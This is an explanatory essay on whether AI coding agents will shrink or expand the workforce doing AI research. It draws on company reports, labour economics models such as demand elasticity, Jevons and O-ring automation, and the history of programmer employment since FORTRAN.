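# Would automating coding shrink or expand the human workforce doing AI research?

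## What the question means and what AI research work consists of

AI companies employ researchers and engineers to work out how to improve AI models and then to build them. Much of that work has always been writing software. Since 2025, a growing share of the coding has been done by coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. People disagree about whether the companies will need fewer staff or more as a result. The disagreement is partly about jobs and partly about how fast AI will advance, since the agents' code is used to build the next generation of agents.

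Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has so far automated most of its coding without shrinking its staff. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that went into the company's products and systems, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic has kept hiring and had more than 3,500 employees in October 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026).

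This isn't a contradiction, because 80 percent of the code is not 80 percent of the work. The figure counts only lines of code. It doesn't measure the other work people at an AI company do, or how much more research the company now attempts.

### One research project, step by step

Anthropic divides the building of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) into engineering, which means writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training, and research, which means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, divides the work more finely. It borrows its method from O\*NET, a catalogue of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, and sorts more than sixty AI research tasks into six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. OpenAI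 has since used the same categories to classify its own agents' work.

To see how these fit together, suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn mathematics faster if it were trained on easy problems before hard ones.

Somebody first has to choose this question over the others, which involves no code. Pursuing it will take weeks of attention and a share of the company's computers, and a dozen colleagues have ideas that need the same resources. Automated coding may even make the choice harder. Anthropic describes having far more new ideas, tools and initiatives than it can pursue.

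Then the researcher designs the experiment and produces a plan. The plan specifies the size of the model, the comparison (presumably the same problems in random order), the test that will measure the result, and the number of repeats needed to rule out luck.

The next step is to write a program that sorts the problems by difficulty, change the training program, and write a test that scores the finished model. This is coding in the ordinary sense, and agents took over this step first.

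The code then has to run on specialised chips that other projects also need. It uses experiment compute, the computing power a company sets aside for testing ideas rather than for training or running released models. A four-day training run is no shorter when an agent, rather than a person, wrote the program. Someone also has to monitor the run, which Epoch AI lists as a separate kind of work from maintaining the chip clusters.

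When a run goes wrong, the researcher looks for the fault. Most of this work is also coding, and agents can be very good at it. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and a little text about the problem. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

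Suppose the run finishes and the model's score has gone up by two points. The ordering may have helped, the gain may be noise, or the sorting program may have let some of the test problems into the training data. Code can draw the charts and compute the statistics, but the researcher still has to decide which explanation is right.

The last step is to decide whether to drop the idea, test it again on a larger model at much greater cost, or add it to the company's main training run. Epoch AI says that decisions like these, such as whether to scale up a training recipe, require some "taste", and that people disagree about them. The researcher must also explain the result to colleagues, who want to use the same chips for their own work.

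The coding steps are writing and debugging the program, and parts of running and analysing the experiment. Choosing the question, designing the experiment, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next make up what researchers call research judgement or research taste. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) points out that a failure at any one step can hold up the whole loop.

Jobs at AI companies don't divide neatly into coding and research, so the number of coders at a company isn't the number of jobs at risk. Anthropic tells applicants on its recruitment page, *Join the team*, that its engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering. Most people there do a mix of tasks, some of which an AI agent can now do.

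### What "fewer people" can mean

Take a laboratory with 100 researchers who finish 20 projects a year, so that each project uses five person-years of labour. Coding agents arrive and cut this to two and a half. The number of people the laboratory needs is the number of projects multiplied by the labour in each:

people needed = projects per year × person-years per project

If the laboratory still wants 20 projects, it needs 50 people. If it wants 40, it needs the same 100 as before, and if it wants 60, it needs 150. The labour needed for a given amount of research has halved in every case, but headcount, the number of people employed, falls in the first, stays the same in the second and rises in the third.

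Writers on the subject often conflate labour per unit of output with the total size of the workforce. Anthropic's claim that a company with 100 employees can increasingly match the output of one ten times its size is about labour per unit of output. It would hold whether companies shrank to a tenth of their size or stayed the same size and did ten times as much.

"Total headcount" may refer to one company, all AI companies or everyone who programs for a living, and one company can grow by hiring people away from another. Layoffs are a poor measure of changes in headcount, since an employer can also shrink by not replacing people who leave. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, reports few layoffs but reduced hiring. A company's headcount also includes people outside research, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Anthropic has emphasised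 hiring for nontechnical roles. OpenAI calls any member of its research organisation a "researcher", including some who build infrastructure or manage projects.

The mix of people a company employs can change while the total rises, so new graduates may struggle to get hired at a company that is growing. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring, and that hiring managers were putting more weight on autonomy and judgement relative to technical expertise.

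### How far the automation goes

"Automating coding" can mean several things, and the effect on jobs may differ between them. In the first stage, AI helps people code, and a programmer accepts suggestions or delegates small pieces but stays in charge of the program. In the second, AI does all the coding, while people specify what they want and evaluate the results. In the third, AI also supplies the research judgement. The table shows how these stages apply to the steps of the project above.

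| Step | AI helps people code | AI does all the coding | AI also supplies the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People | AI |
| Designing the experiment | People | People | AI |
| Writing the code | People, with AI | AI | AI |
| Running it | People, with AI | AI, under direction | AI |
| Finding faults | People, with AI | AI | AI |
| Reading the results | People | People | AI |
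| Deciding what comes next | People | People | AI |

Real laboratories are messier than this. In a project Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Automation also proceeds task by task, so Epoch AI rates each task separately on a scale from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). At 2, a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person corrects it along the way and approves the result.

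Judgement comes in degrees too. Anthropic describes an engineer's usual career as a progression from tasks someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken button, to goals with the method left open, such as finding out why the network slows down under load, and then to deciding what the team should build next quarter. It says Claude can now take on goals with open methods, but large gaps remain in choosing the goals. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both companies place themselves somewhere near the middle column, with people still setting the direction.

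While AI only helps people code, people still work on every step of every project, and headcount depends mostly on how much more research the company wants once each project takes less labour. Once AI does all the coding, jobs that consist only of writing code to order disappear. People who can choose questions and judge results can each steer many more projects, which may make them more valuable to the company. The mix of people then almost has to change, but the total could rise or fall. If AI supplies the judgement as well, more research no longer requires more researchers. Anthropic expects that people would then work mostly on oversight and verification, but it is unclear how many people that would employ.

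Evidence from one stage is therefore a weak guide to the next. Even a sound study of programmers using an AI assistant can be of little help in understanding a company where nobody types code.

### Three views

Kent Beck, a programmer and writer on software, asked whether cheaper coding would lead to fewer programmers or more. He observed that economics supports both answers, because machines replace labour but people also find more uses for things that become cheaper. Beck declined to predict which effect would be larger, but others have made predictions.

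Some people expect cheaper coding to expand the workforce. In *Will AI take away the coding jobs?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2023) argued that AI tools would increase the number of coders because demand for what they make would grow. He compared the change to the spread of machine tools in manufacturing. Smith did not rule out that AI could make people obsolete, but thought it more likely to raise the value of their labour.

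The opposite view is that AI replaces people and shrinks the workforce. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called software engineers "the first domino", with the rest of knowledge work to follow. Vredenburgh and Wong object in *Will AI replace coders* (2026) that such predictions infer effects on jobs from what a model can do, with little evidence for the link. But Anthropic, in its Economic Policy Framework (2026), allows that AI may become a general substitute for human labour, in which case displaced workers could no longer move to other tasks as they usually have. In July 2026 the company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, explained why no "white-collar bloodbath" had come yet, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (2026).

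On a third view, the other steps become bottlenecks, which are slow but necessary steps that limit the whole process however fast the rest becomes. If coding takes half of a project's time, making it instant only doubles the project's speed, an example of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Lorin Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, interprets Anthropic's own staffing study this way, with human attention as the limit. Hochstein draws on cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science that developed in response to the automation of the 1980s. Its central idea is that automation changes the work people do and doesn't simply reduce it. On this view, both the speedup and the effect on jobs stay limited because the slow steps still need people.

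Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) presents the need for people as either limiting the productivity gains from AI or keeping everyone employed, though it could easily do both.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more. The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence, as *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts. Some writers reserve the term for full automation. Anthropic uses it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and says that no such system exists yet. In the looser sense, the process has already begun, since Claude writes much of the code used to build the next Claude.

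In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 percent. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology quoted in Scientific American, complained that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train".

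Staffing matters here because the loop may not be able to run without people. Suppose each round of improvement takes 1,000 hours of human judgement and the staff can supply 10,000 hours a year. The company can then complete at most ten rounds a year, no matter how quickly the agents write code. It can raise that limit by hiring, which takes time and money, or the AI can raise it by reducing the hours of judgement each round requires.

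Because of the second route, the loop could keep speeding up even if it still needed people. Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires good research taste, progress would still compound, because each person would steer far more work. That seems right as long as the human hours per round keep falling. If they settle at some minimum, a fixed staff can only complete rounds at a fixed pace, and going faster requires employing more people. Self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in people, computing power or other outside inputs, would then be impossible.

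People already seem to hold up the agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in Wilmers and colleagues' study, waiting for human input took up 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. Five times as many people wouldn't necessarily get five times as much done, though. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. An agent sitting idle overnight may matter little to the company, and the next experiment may be waiting for chips anyway. If people were no longer involved at all, Anthropic expects that the pace of the work would depend on the supply of computing power and how quickly AI finds more efficient ways to use it.

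## Theory: when making work cheaper employs more people

The laboratory with 100 researchers would want more projects if each took less labour. How many more depends on demand elasticity, which is the percentage rise in the amount people buy when the price falls by one percent.

### When AI only makes people faster

In the simplest case, people still do all the work and a new tool speeds them up. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works this out for a cloth industry. Competition pushes the price of cloth down to the cost of the labour in it, so the price halves when productivity doubles. Customers then buy more cloth, but each yard takes half the labour.

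Let a be the factor by which productivity rises and e the demand elasticity. The price falls to 1/a of its old level. If the elasticity is the same at every price, customers buy a^e times as much, and each unit needs 1/a as much labour. Multiplying the two gives the change in employment:

employment after ÷ employment before = a^e × 1/a = a^(e − 1)

Suppose productivity doubles, so each unit of work takes half the labour. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers buy about 2.83 times as much, and the laboratory grows from 100 people to about 141. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy only about 1.41 times as much, and the laboratory shrinks to about 71 people. With an elasticity of exactly 1, customers buy twice as much, and headcount stays at 100.

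All this assumes that customers get the whole saving. If the company kept its price the same and took the saving as profit, customers would have no reason to buy more, and half the jobs would disappear.

Elasticity also changes as a product gets cheaper. Bessen explains this with an idea from the nineteenth-century French engineer Jules Dupuit, who noticed that people value the same good differently for different uses. When stone is expensive, people buy it only for uses where no other material will work, but as the price falls, they also use it in place of brick and to pave roads. Eventually they are already buying stone for most of the uses they value, and further price cuts add few sales.

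To see what this does to jobs, suppose businesses could use 100 different programs, worth $1,000, $2,000, and so on up to $100,000. A programmer costs $100,000 a year, and labour is the only cost. Businesses buy every program worth more than its price. In the table, productivity doubles with each row.

| Price of a program | Programs bought | Programmers employed |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 20 | 16 |
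| $40,000 | 60 | 24 |
| $20,000 | 80 | 16 |
| $10,000 | 90 | 9 |

The first doubling adds eight jobs, the second removes those eight, and the third removes seven more. Bessen proves that demand turns from elastic to inelastic in this way for several common distributions of value, including the normal distribution. A long period in which better tools created jobs is therefore weak evidence that the next tool will. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) regards demand for software as still elastic but accepts that it could run out, as demand for cloth did.

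### When AI can replace people

Bessen's model leaves out machines that replace human labour completely, which Bessen considers rare. That assumption is harder to accept for coding agents, which can finish some tasks without a human writing any code. An alternative is to treat AI as a separate input that a company buys alongside human labour and can use in place of it.

The elasticity of substitution, which economists write as σ (sigma), measures how easily the company can do so. If AI becomes one percent cheaper relative to people, the company raises its ratio of AI to people by σ percent. At σ = 0, the company needs AI and people in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers. At a very high σ, AI and people are nearly interchangeable.

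Hamermesh (1984), in *The Demand for Labor in the Long Run*, derives what happens to one input when the price of the other changes. The derivation assumes fixed wages, competitive markets and constant returns to scale, meaning that twice as much of both inputs produces twice the output. Applied to AI, a one percent fall in its price changes the number of people employed by

s × (e − σ) percent

where s is AI's share of the company's costs.

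The formula combines two effects. The scale effect adds jobs. If AI makes up a share s of costs, a one percent fall in its price makes the finished product s percent cheaper. Customers then buy s × e percent more of it, so the company needs more of every input, including people.

The substitution effect removes jobs because the company also uses more AI and fewer people for each unit it produces. The ratio of AI to people rises by σ percent. If output stays the same, the added AI must exactly replace the work of the people who leave, so the number of people falls by s × σ percent. Subtracting this from the scale effect gives the formula.

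Suppose AI is 20 percent of costs, demand elasticity is 1.5, and the price of AI falls by 10 percent. The product becomes 2 percent cheaper and sales rise by 3 percent. Without substitution, the number of staff would also rise by 3 percent. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and staff, is 0.5, substitution lowers that increase by 1 percentage point, so staff rise by about 2 percent. If σ is 2, substitution subtracts 4 points, so staff fall by about 1 percent even though sales rise by the same amount.

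When a tool only speeds people up, as in the cloth industry, employment grows if e is greater than 1. When AI can also replace people, employment grows only if e is greater than σ, so elastic demand for software is not enough to conclude that programmers are safe. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) also makes job growth conditional on both elastic demand and technology that is a poor substitute for labour.

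*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, with more jobs lost to reduced hiring than to layoffs. At an elasticity of 4, it rose by 0.7 points, and at 8 the rise was too small to distinguish from zero. AI did about a third of the work in each case. The exact figures depend on how the simulated labour market works, but they show that demand can be elastic by the usual definition (above 1) and still not elastic enough to prevent a rise in unemployment.

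Hamermesh's formula holds only for small changes, because AI's share of costs changes as AI gets cheaper. *The elasticity of derived demand, factor substitution, and product demand* corrects a well-known formula that John Hicks derived by wrongly treating cost shares as constant.

A 90 percent fall in the price of AI amounts to about 229 successive falls of one percent, and AI's share of costs changes after each one. Multiplying the formula's result for a one percent fall by 90 would give 18 percent more staff at σ = 0.5 and 9 percent fewer at σ = 2. If the shares change and both elasticities stay constant, the results are 34 percent more and 40 percent fewer. At σ = 2, AI's share of costs grows from 20 percent to 71 percent, so each one percent price cut eliminates more jobs than the one before.

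### What the Jevons paradox predicts

People who expect cheaper coding to create jobs often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines wouldn't make England's coal last longer, because people would find more uses for steam power and the country would burn more coal in total, which it did. Newport, who writes about technology and office work, describes how commentators now apply this to programmers. They argue that if one programmer can do the work of five, software will become so cheap that many more people and organisations will pay for their own.

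The original paradox is about coal, and it fits the first formula if coal replaces labour. More efficient engines got more work out of each ton, and demand for that work was elastic enough that total coal use rose. But coal use rose only because the engines still had to burn coal. If engineers had found a cheaper fuel, steam power would have spread even faster, and coal use could have collapsed.

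For programming, the Jevons paradox predicts more code. It predicts more programmers only if people are still needed to produce that code. Jevons thought that labour-saving machines often ended up increasing the demand for labour. He mentioned seamstresses, some of whom earned far more after the sewing machine arrived, but sewing machines still needed people to operate them.

The blogger davidsj, in *Jevons Inversion*, describes how programming might differ. Someone who is good with spreadsheets but can't write code can now tell an agent what they want, test the result and try again until it works. An office worker who needed data reformatted used to do it by hand or ask the engineering department and wait for weeks. Now an agent writes them a program in minutes, and they run it once and forget about it. In this account, there is far more software than before, and in a loose sense far more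 people making it, but there are fewer jobs for professionals who build similar applications at one company after another. davidsj expects specialists to remain in demand for databases, compilers and other complex systems where errors have serious consequences, but thinks they are a smaller group than today's professional programmers.

The equivalent at an AI company would be a researcher who used to need an engineer to build each experiment and now asks an AI agent. The company could run many more experiments while hiring fewer engineers. It might still hire more researchers if it had more good questions than people to pursue them.

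### The tasks that remain

A second argument for job growth is that automating some steps of a process generally makes the remaining human steps more valuable. The economist David Autor made this argument in 2015, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes. He drew on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, a product is only worth something if every step goes right, so improving one step makes getting the others right more valuable.

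*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The worker's output is the quality of all the tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend that time on the others.

Suppose a researcher splits ten hours between coding and judgement. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the two qualities multiplied together. With five hours on each, output is 5 × 5 = 25. If an agent takes over the coding at a quality of 4, slightly worse than the researcher's, the researcher can put all ten hours into judgement, and output rises to 4 × 10 = 40. Automation raises output as long as the agent's coding quality is above 2.5, half the researcher's.

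The general version, which Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, goes through step by step, has n tasks, of which machines take over k at quality θ. If T is the quality the worker could reach by spending all the time on a single task, output changes from (T/n)^n to

θ^k × (T/(n − k))^(n − k)

The second factor is what Imas calls the focus effect. The usual measures of a job's "exposure" to AI add up its tasks one by one. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that, because of the focus effect, when a job's tasks depend on one another, these measures overstate how many people AI will displace.

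They show that labour income can rise, but this doesn't mean more people will have jobs. A researcher whose output rises from 25 to 40 is more valuable, but the company needs fewer such researchers to do the same amount of research. Imas gives the example of a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can later make ten a day and customers want no more calculators than before, the firm dismisses nine of them. The number of jobs still depends on demand elasticity, however valuable the remaining tasks become.

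Pay and employment can even move in opposite directions. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compared two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over. Accounting clerks lost the easier part of their job and were left with solving problems that required training. Fewer people were qualified for the remaining work, so the theory predicts higher wages and lower employment. Between 1980 and 2018, their average hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation, and their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder tasks, such as computing prices, and left counting and stocking, which almost anyone could do. Their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

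The same pattern held across 303 occupations. But Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation in a footnote: accounting clerks may have become so productive that demand for their work ran out. The model rules this out by assuming a demand elasticity above one.

Coding is the easy part of some AI research jobs and the hard part of others. For a scientist who chooses the questions and writes code to answer them, agents remove the more routine part of the job, and the theory predicts better pay for a smaller group. For an engineer whose main skill is writing difficult code, agents remove the expert part. They may also open the field to people who were never good programmers, such as a mathematician with useful ideas about training. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) notes that one technology can raise the barriers to some occupations and lower them for others.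 Anthropic's shift towards hiring for judgement fits the view that judgement is becoming the scarce skill.

Companies may automate even some tasks that people do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps that a company can give to people or to AI. It shows that it can be cheapest to have AI do several consecutive steps, even if people are better at some of them. This is probably because handing work back and forth takes time. For example, if an agent writes an experiment's code, runs it and analyses the output, it may not be worth interrupting the agent so that a person with slightly better judgement can decide when to stop a failing run.

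Employers also have the strongest reason to automate a job's last remaining task. In Imas's example, a company can spend $10 million to automate one task. It keeps paying the worker's salary if 19 other tasks still need a person, but saves the whole salary if this is the only task left. Workers could therefore become steadily more valuable and then lose their jobs quite suddenly. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, warns that pay becomes harder to predict even before that, once full automation is a credible threat. The worker's contribution may be worth more than ever, but the employer has a better alternative to paying for it.

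When machines do all n tasks, output is θ^n and the worker's time no longer appears in the formula, so the argument from remaining tasks can't be used to predict jobs. Whether that point ever comes depends partly on the nature of the work. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, discusses two versions of a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In one, tasks can be arbitrarily complex, so people can always move to harder ones, and workers keep their share of income at least for a while. In the other, complexity has an upper limit, and workers' share collapses when AI eventually reaches it. Research may seem like the best example of work without such a limit, since answering one question usually raises harder ones, but people will keep their jobs only if they can answer the harder questions better or more cheaply than AI can.

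### Demand inside a research laboratory

AI labs do not sell individual experiments, so there is no market in which to observe the elasticity of demand for them. A company's decision about how much to spend on research depends on what its rivals are doing and what investors expect.

The simplest case is a fixed dollar budget. If the cost of a project halves, the laboratory can run twice as many projects, so the elasticity is exactly 1. If people do all the work, headcount doesn't change, because the same money pays the same number of people. If the budget also pays for AI, the second formula becomes s × (1 − σ), and headcount grows when σ is below 1 and shrinks when it is above 1.

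Elasticity would be lower than 1 if the company had a definite goal, such as matching a rival's model, and saved the leftover money. It would be higher than 1 if the company responded to cheaper research by spending more in total. Investors might put in more money once each dollar bought more progress, or the company might fear that a rival with the same agents would pull ahead. But competition might not raise spending if companies are fighting over a market of fixed value, because the most that each should spend to win it depends on that value, however cheap a project becomes.

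Companies could also delay research if they expect programs to get cheaper. Beck asks why anyone would pay for a program today if it will cost less tomorrow, and answers that people often give in to the urge to try things now when trying is almost free. A company racing its competitors has even less reason to wait.

Research budgets can also grow for reasons unrelated to the cost of research, such as rising sales or investors' enthusiasm for AI. A company may then hire people even though agents have reduced the number it needs per dollar of budget. Anthropic's growth since 2025 is therefore compatible with an elasticity above or below 1.

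Hamermesh's formula also assumes a company can hire as many people as it wants at the going wage. Experienced AI researchers are scarce, so if demand for them rises, part of the effect will be higher pay rather than more hiring. A shortage of computing power could also prevent the company from running the extra projects.

A low σ protects researchers' jobs but also limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose a company spends 20 percent of a fixed research budget on AI and the rest on people, and AI then becomes free. If σ is 0.5, the company can spend the whole budget on people and employ 25 percent more of them. Its research output rises by about 56 percent and then stops, because AI can't get any cheaper and further growth requires more people. If σ is 2, output has no such ceiling, and the number of staff shrinks towards zero as AI gets cheaper.

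But σ depends on what AI can do. An agent that only writes code can't replace a researcher's judgement at any price, but part of that judgement becomes replaceable once an agent has some of its own. A laboratory could therefore add staff through several generations of coding agents and start cutting staff with the next one.

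## Programming tools and the number of programmers since the 1950s

Programmers have been through several generations of labour-saving tools. People repeatedly predicted that the next tool would reduce the need for programmers, yet the number of people making software kept growing. It is less clear whether the tools caused that growth.

### FORTRAN

In the early 1950s, programmers wrote a computer's instructions one at a time. To solve a quadratic equation, they had to break the formula into separate multiplications, additions and movements of data. FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957 for its 704 computer, let them type something close to the formula. A program called a compiler then translated it into machine instructions.

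John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project, proposed it partly for economic reasons. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), he recalls that the programmers at a computer centre cost at least as much as the computer, which spent a quarter to half of its time on debugging. Programming and debugging therefore made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of operating a computer, and that share would rise as computers got cheaper.

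In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) reported that FORTRAN had cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been, as they had expected. In their one example, a programmer took a one-day course, spent some time with the manual and wrote a 47-statement program in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, so the programmer used the output to find the faulty statement and rewrote it. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. With eight-hour days, that makes coding in FORTRAN about six times faster, though Backus and colleagues warned that a single case picked by a tool's own makers is seldom a good measure.

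The saving on a whole scientific problem was smaller, because preparation made up only about two-thirds of the cost and the rest was mostly running the machine. If a problem cost $300, cutting the $200 of preparation to a fifth would bring the total down to $140, so a fivefold gain in coding would only roughly halve the cost. Debugging also remained difficult. In its 1954 proposal, the team had predicted that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", which Backus later called "hopelessly optimistic". Because of that optimism, the first version did little to help programmers find their mistakes.

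Programmers had doubted that a machine could write efficient code, but they adopted FORTRAN quickly once its compiler did. In April 1958, a year after its release, over half of the 26 computer centres surveyed used it for more than half of their problems.

The US census had no category for programmers until 1970, so earlier figures cover broader groups. Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006) lists 18,000 mathematicians and information technologists in 1960 and 157,000 in 1970. Over the same decade, the number of technicians and programmers rose from 181,000 to 397,000. Both groups include people who never programmed, but the number of programmers is unlikely to have fallen.

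The totals also leave out many people who wrote programs. One of FORTRAN's goals was to let engineers and scientists write programs themselves, and the census still counted a physicist who learned FORTRAN as a physicist.

### Programming without programmers

COBOL followed in 1960 and did for payrolls and accounts roughly what FORTRAN had done for science. Roger Clarke, a consultant on information systems, reports a rule of thumb from the period that programmers wrote about as many lines a day in the new languages as in the old ones, so their productivity rose with the number of machine instructions in each line. The rule probably overstated the gain, since each statement in the FORTRAN example produced about 21 instructions but the programmer estimated only a sixfold saving in coding time. Clarke adds that the new languages required less skill.

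By the early 1970s, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expected programming tools to slow growth in the number of programmers. For *Computer Manpower Outlook* (1974), Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues interviewed officials at seven computer manufacturers and visited more than 130 organisations that used computers. Most of the manufacturers expected better software to reduce the demand for programmers. One official said that programs that could write simpler programs would hold the number of programmers steady. Another thought that programmers would still have to design the overall system, however easy programming languages became.

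The bureau forecast that the number of programmers would grow from 176,500 in 1970 to 250,000 in 1980, far more slowly than before. The actual number in 1980 was more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2025), which cites a Washington Post analysis of government survey data. The two figures may not cover the same people, but the forecast was almost certainly too low. The forecast was more accurate about the mix of jobs. Critchlow and colleagues expected faster growth for systems analysts, who work out what a computer system should do, than for programmers. One of the organisations they visited had already noticed that newer software left its staff with less routine coding and more analysis to do.

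With the "fourth-generation" languages of the 1980s, a user described the report or data they wanted, and the software worked out the steps. James Martin, a prominent consultant, promoted these languages in a book called *Application Development Without Programmers*. In the preface, which Simon Willison quotes in *Application development without programmers*, Martin observed that computers had become cheaper than people. He wrote that the number of programmers per computer was shrinking so fast that most computers would have to work at least partly without them.

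Martin was right about the ratio of programmers to computers. *Occupations in Information Technology* (Beckhusen 2016) reports that annual sales of personal computers rose from about 1 million in 1980 to nearly 20 million in 1990. The number of information technology (IT) workers only doubled, from 781,000 to 1.5 million. Most of the new machines ran packaged programs, and their owners never hired a programmer. But there were so many new machines that IT employment still rose, contrary to what the title of Martin's book might suggest.

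Fourth-generation languages found lasting uses in databases, reports and websites, but they didn't take over programming. *Fourth Generation Languages Update*, a report by the market research firm INPUT, was subtitled "Potential Unrealized" and described the claims for these languages as "all too familiar" to anyone who knew the history of programming languages.

Companies in the 1980s also bought computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which let analysts draw a program's structure as diagrams and could generate some of the code. INPUT's *Software Productivity* (1986) covers development tools, maintenance tools and new languages, and companies often used several of these at once. National job counts can't isolate the effect of any one of them, but they do show that together they did not shrink the IT workforce.

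### Programmers and software developers

From the 1990s, the number of programmers depends heavily on which job titles are counted. Official US statistics distinguish computer programmers from software developers, whom the 2000 census called software engineers. In the definitions Beckhusen reproduces, programmers write and test code from specifications that developers or others have written. Developers analyse what users need, then design and build the software.

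The U.S. Census Bureau's *1990 Census Redistributed Occupation Data Compared to Census 2000 Occupation Data* sorts workers from both years into the same categories. Between 1990 and 2000, the number of programmers fell by 6 percent while the number of software engineers almost tripled. The two groups together grew by 45 percent. The number of programmers employed full time then fell from 689,000 in 2000 to 352,000 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly series *Employed full time*.

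| Year | Computer programmers | Software developers or engineers | All IT workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 177,000 | no separate category | 450,000 |
| 1980 | over 300,000 | no separate category | 781,000 |
| 1990 | 707,000 | 244,000 | 1.5 million |
| 2000 | 663,000 | 719,000 | 3.4 million |
| 2010 | 429,000 (full-time) | – | 4.0 million |
| 2014 | 438,000 (full-time) | 1.1 million | 4.6 million |
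| 2025 | 352,000 (full-time) | 2.5 million (February 2026) | – |

The table combines several surveys, so its figures are only roughly comparable. For 2000, the census shows fewer programmers than the series that leaves out part-time and self-employed workers. The IT column is more consistent because Beckhusen converted the older figures to the 2010 categories.

Fortune reported in March 2025 that the United States had fewer programmers than in 1980, although total employment had grown by nearly 75 percent. Vice reported that programming jobs had fallen 27.5 percent while developer jobs had fallen only 0.3 percent, and blamed AI chatbots. AI may have contributed to the latest part of the decline, but about four-fifths of the drop since 2000 had happened by 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. More than half of the drop came between 2000 and 2003, after the dot-com crash.

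Some of the missing programmers only changed job titles. *How many programmers are there?*, from The Computer Boys, a website on the history of programming, attributes much of the later decline to the bureau's revisions of its categories in 1983 and 2000. The formal distinction between programmers and software developers also exaggerates how different the jobs are. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) used the programming skill ratings in O\*NET to measure how important coding is in each occupation. Software developers have no such rating, so Crane and Soto estimated one, partly from the official list of the job's tasks. The estimate was low because the list is mostly about work such as designing software and meeting clients. They overrode it because developers' own descriptions of their work show that they write a lot of code.

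The shift in titles probably still reflects a real change, since jobs that consist only of writing code to order are the easiest for a better tool to replace. The statistics can't show whether the programmers of 2000 became developers or left the field while employers hired younger people as developers.

### Productivity and jobs since 2003

The tools of the past two decades include open-source libraries, collections of free code that anyone can build on, and cloud services, which rent out computing power so that companies needn't run their own machines. Few studies could separate the contribution of each, but Bessen has estimated their combined result. The US software industry's output per software developer, adjusted for price changes, rose by 150 percent between 2003 and 2025. It grew by 3.9 percent a year up to 2022 and by 6.0 percent a year after that.

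The number of developers still rose, reaching a record 2.5 million in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. Bessen attributes the rise to real software output, which grew about 9.3 percent a year, even faster than productivity.

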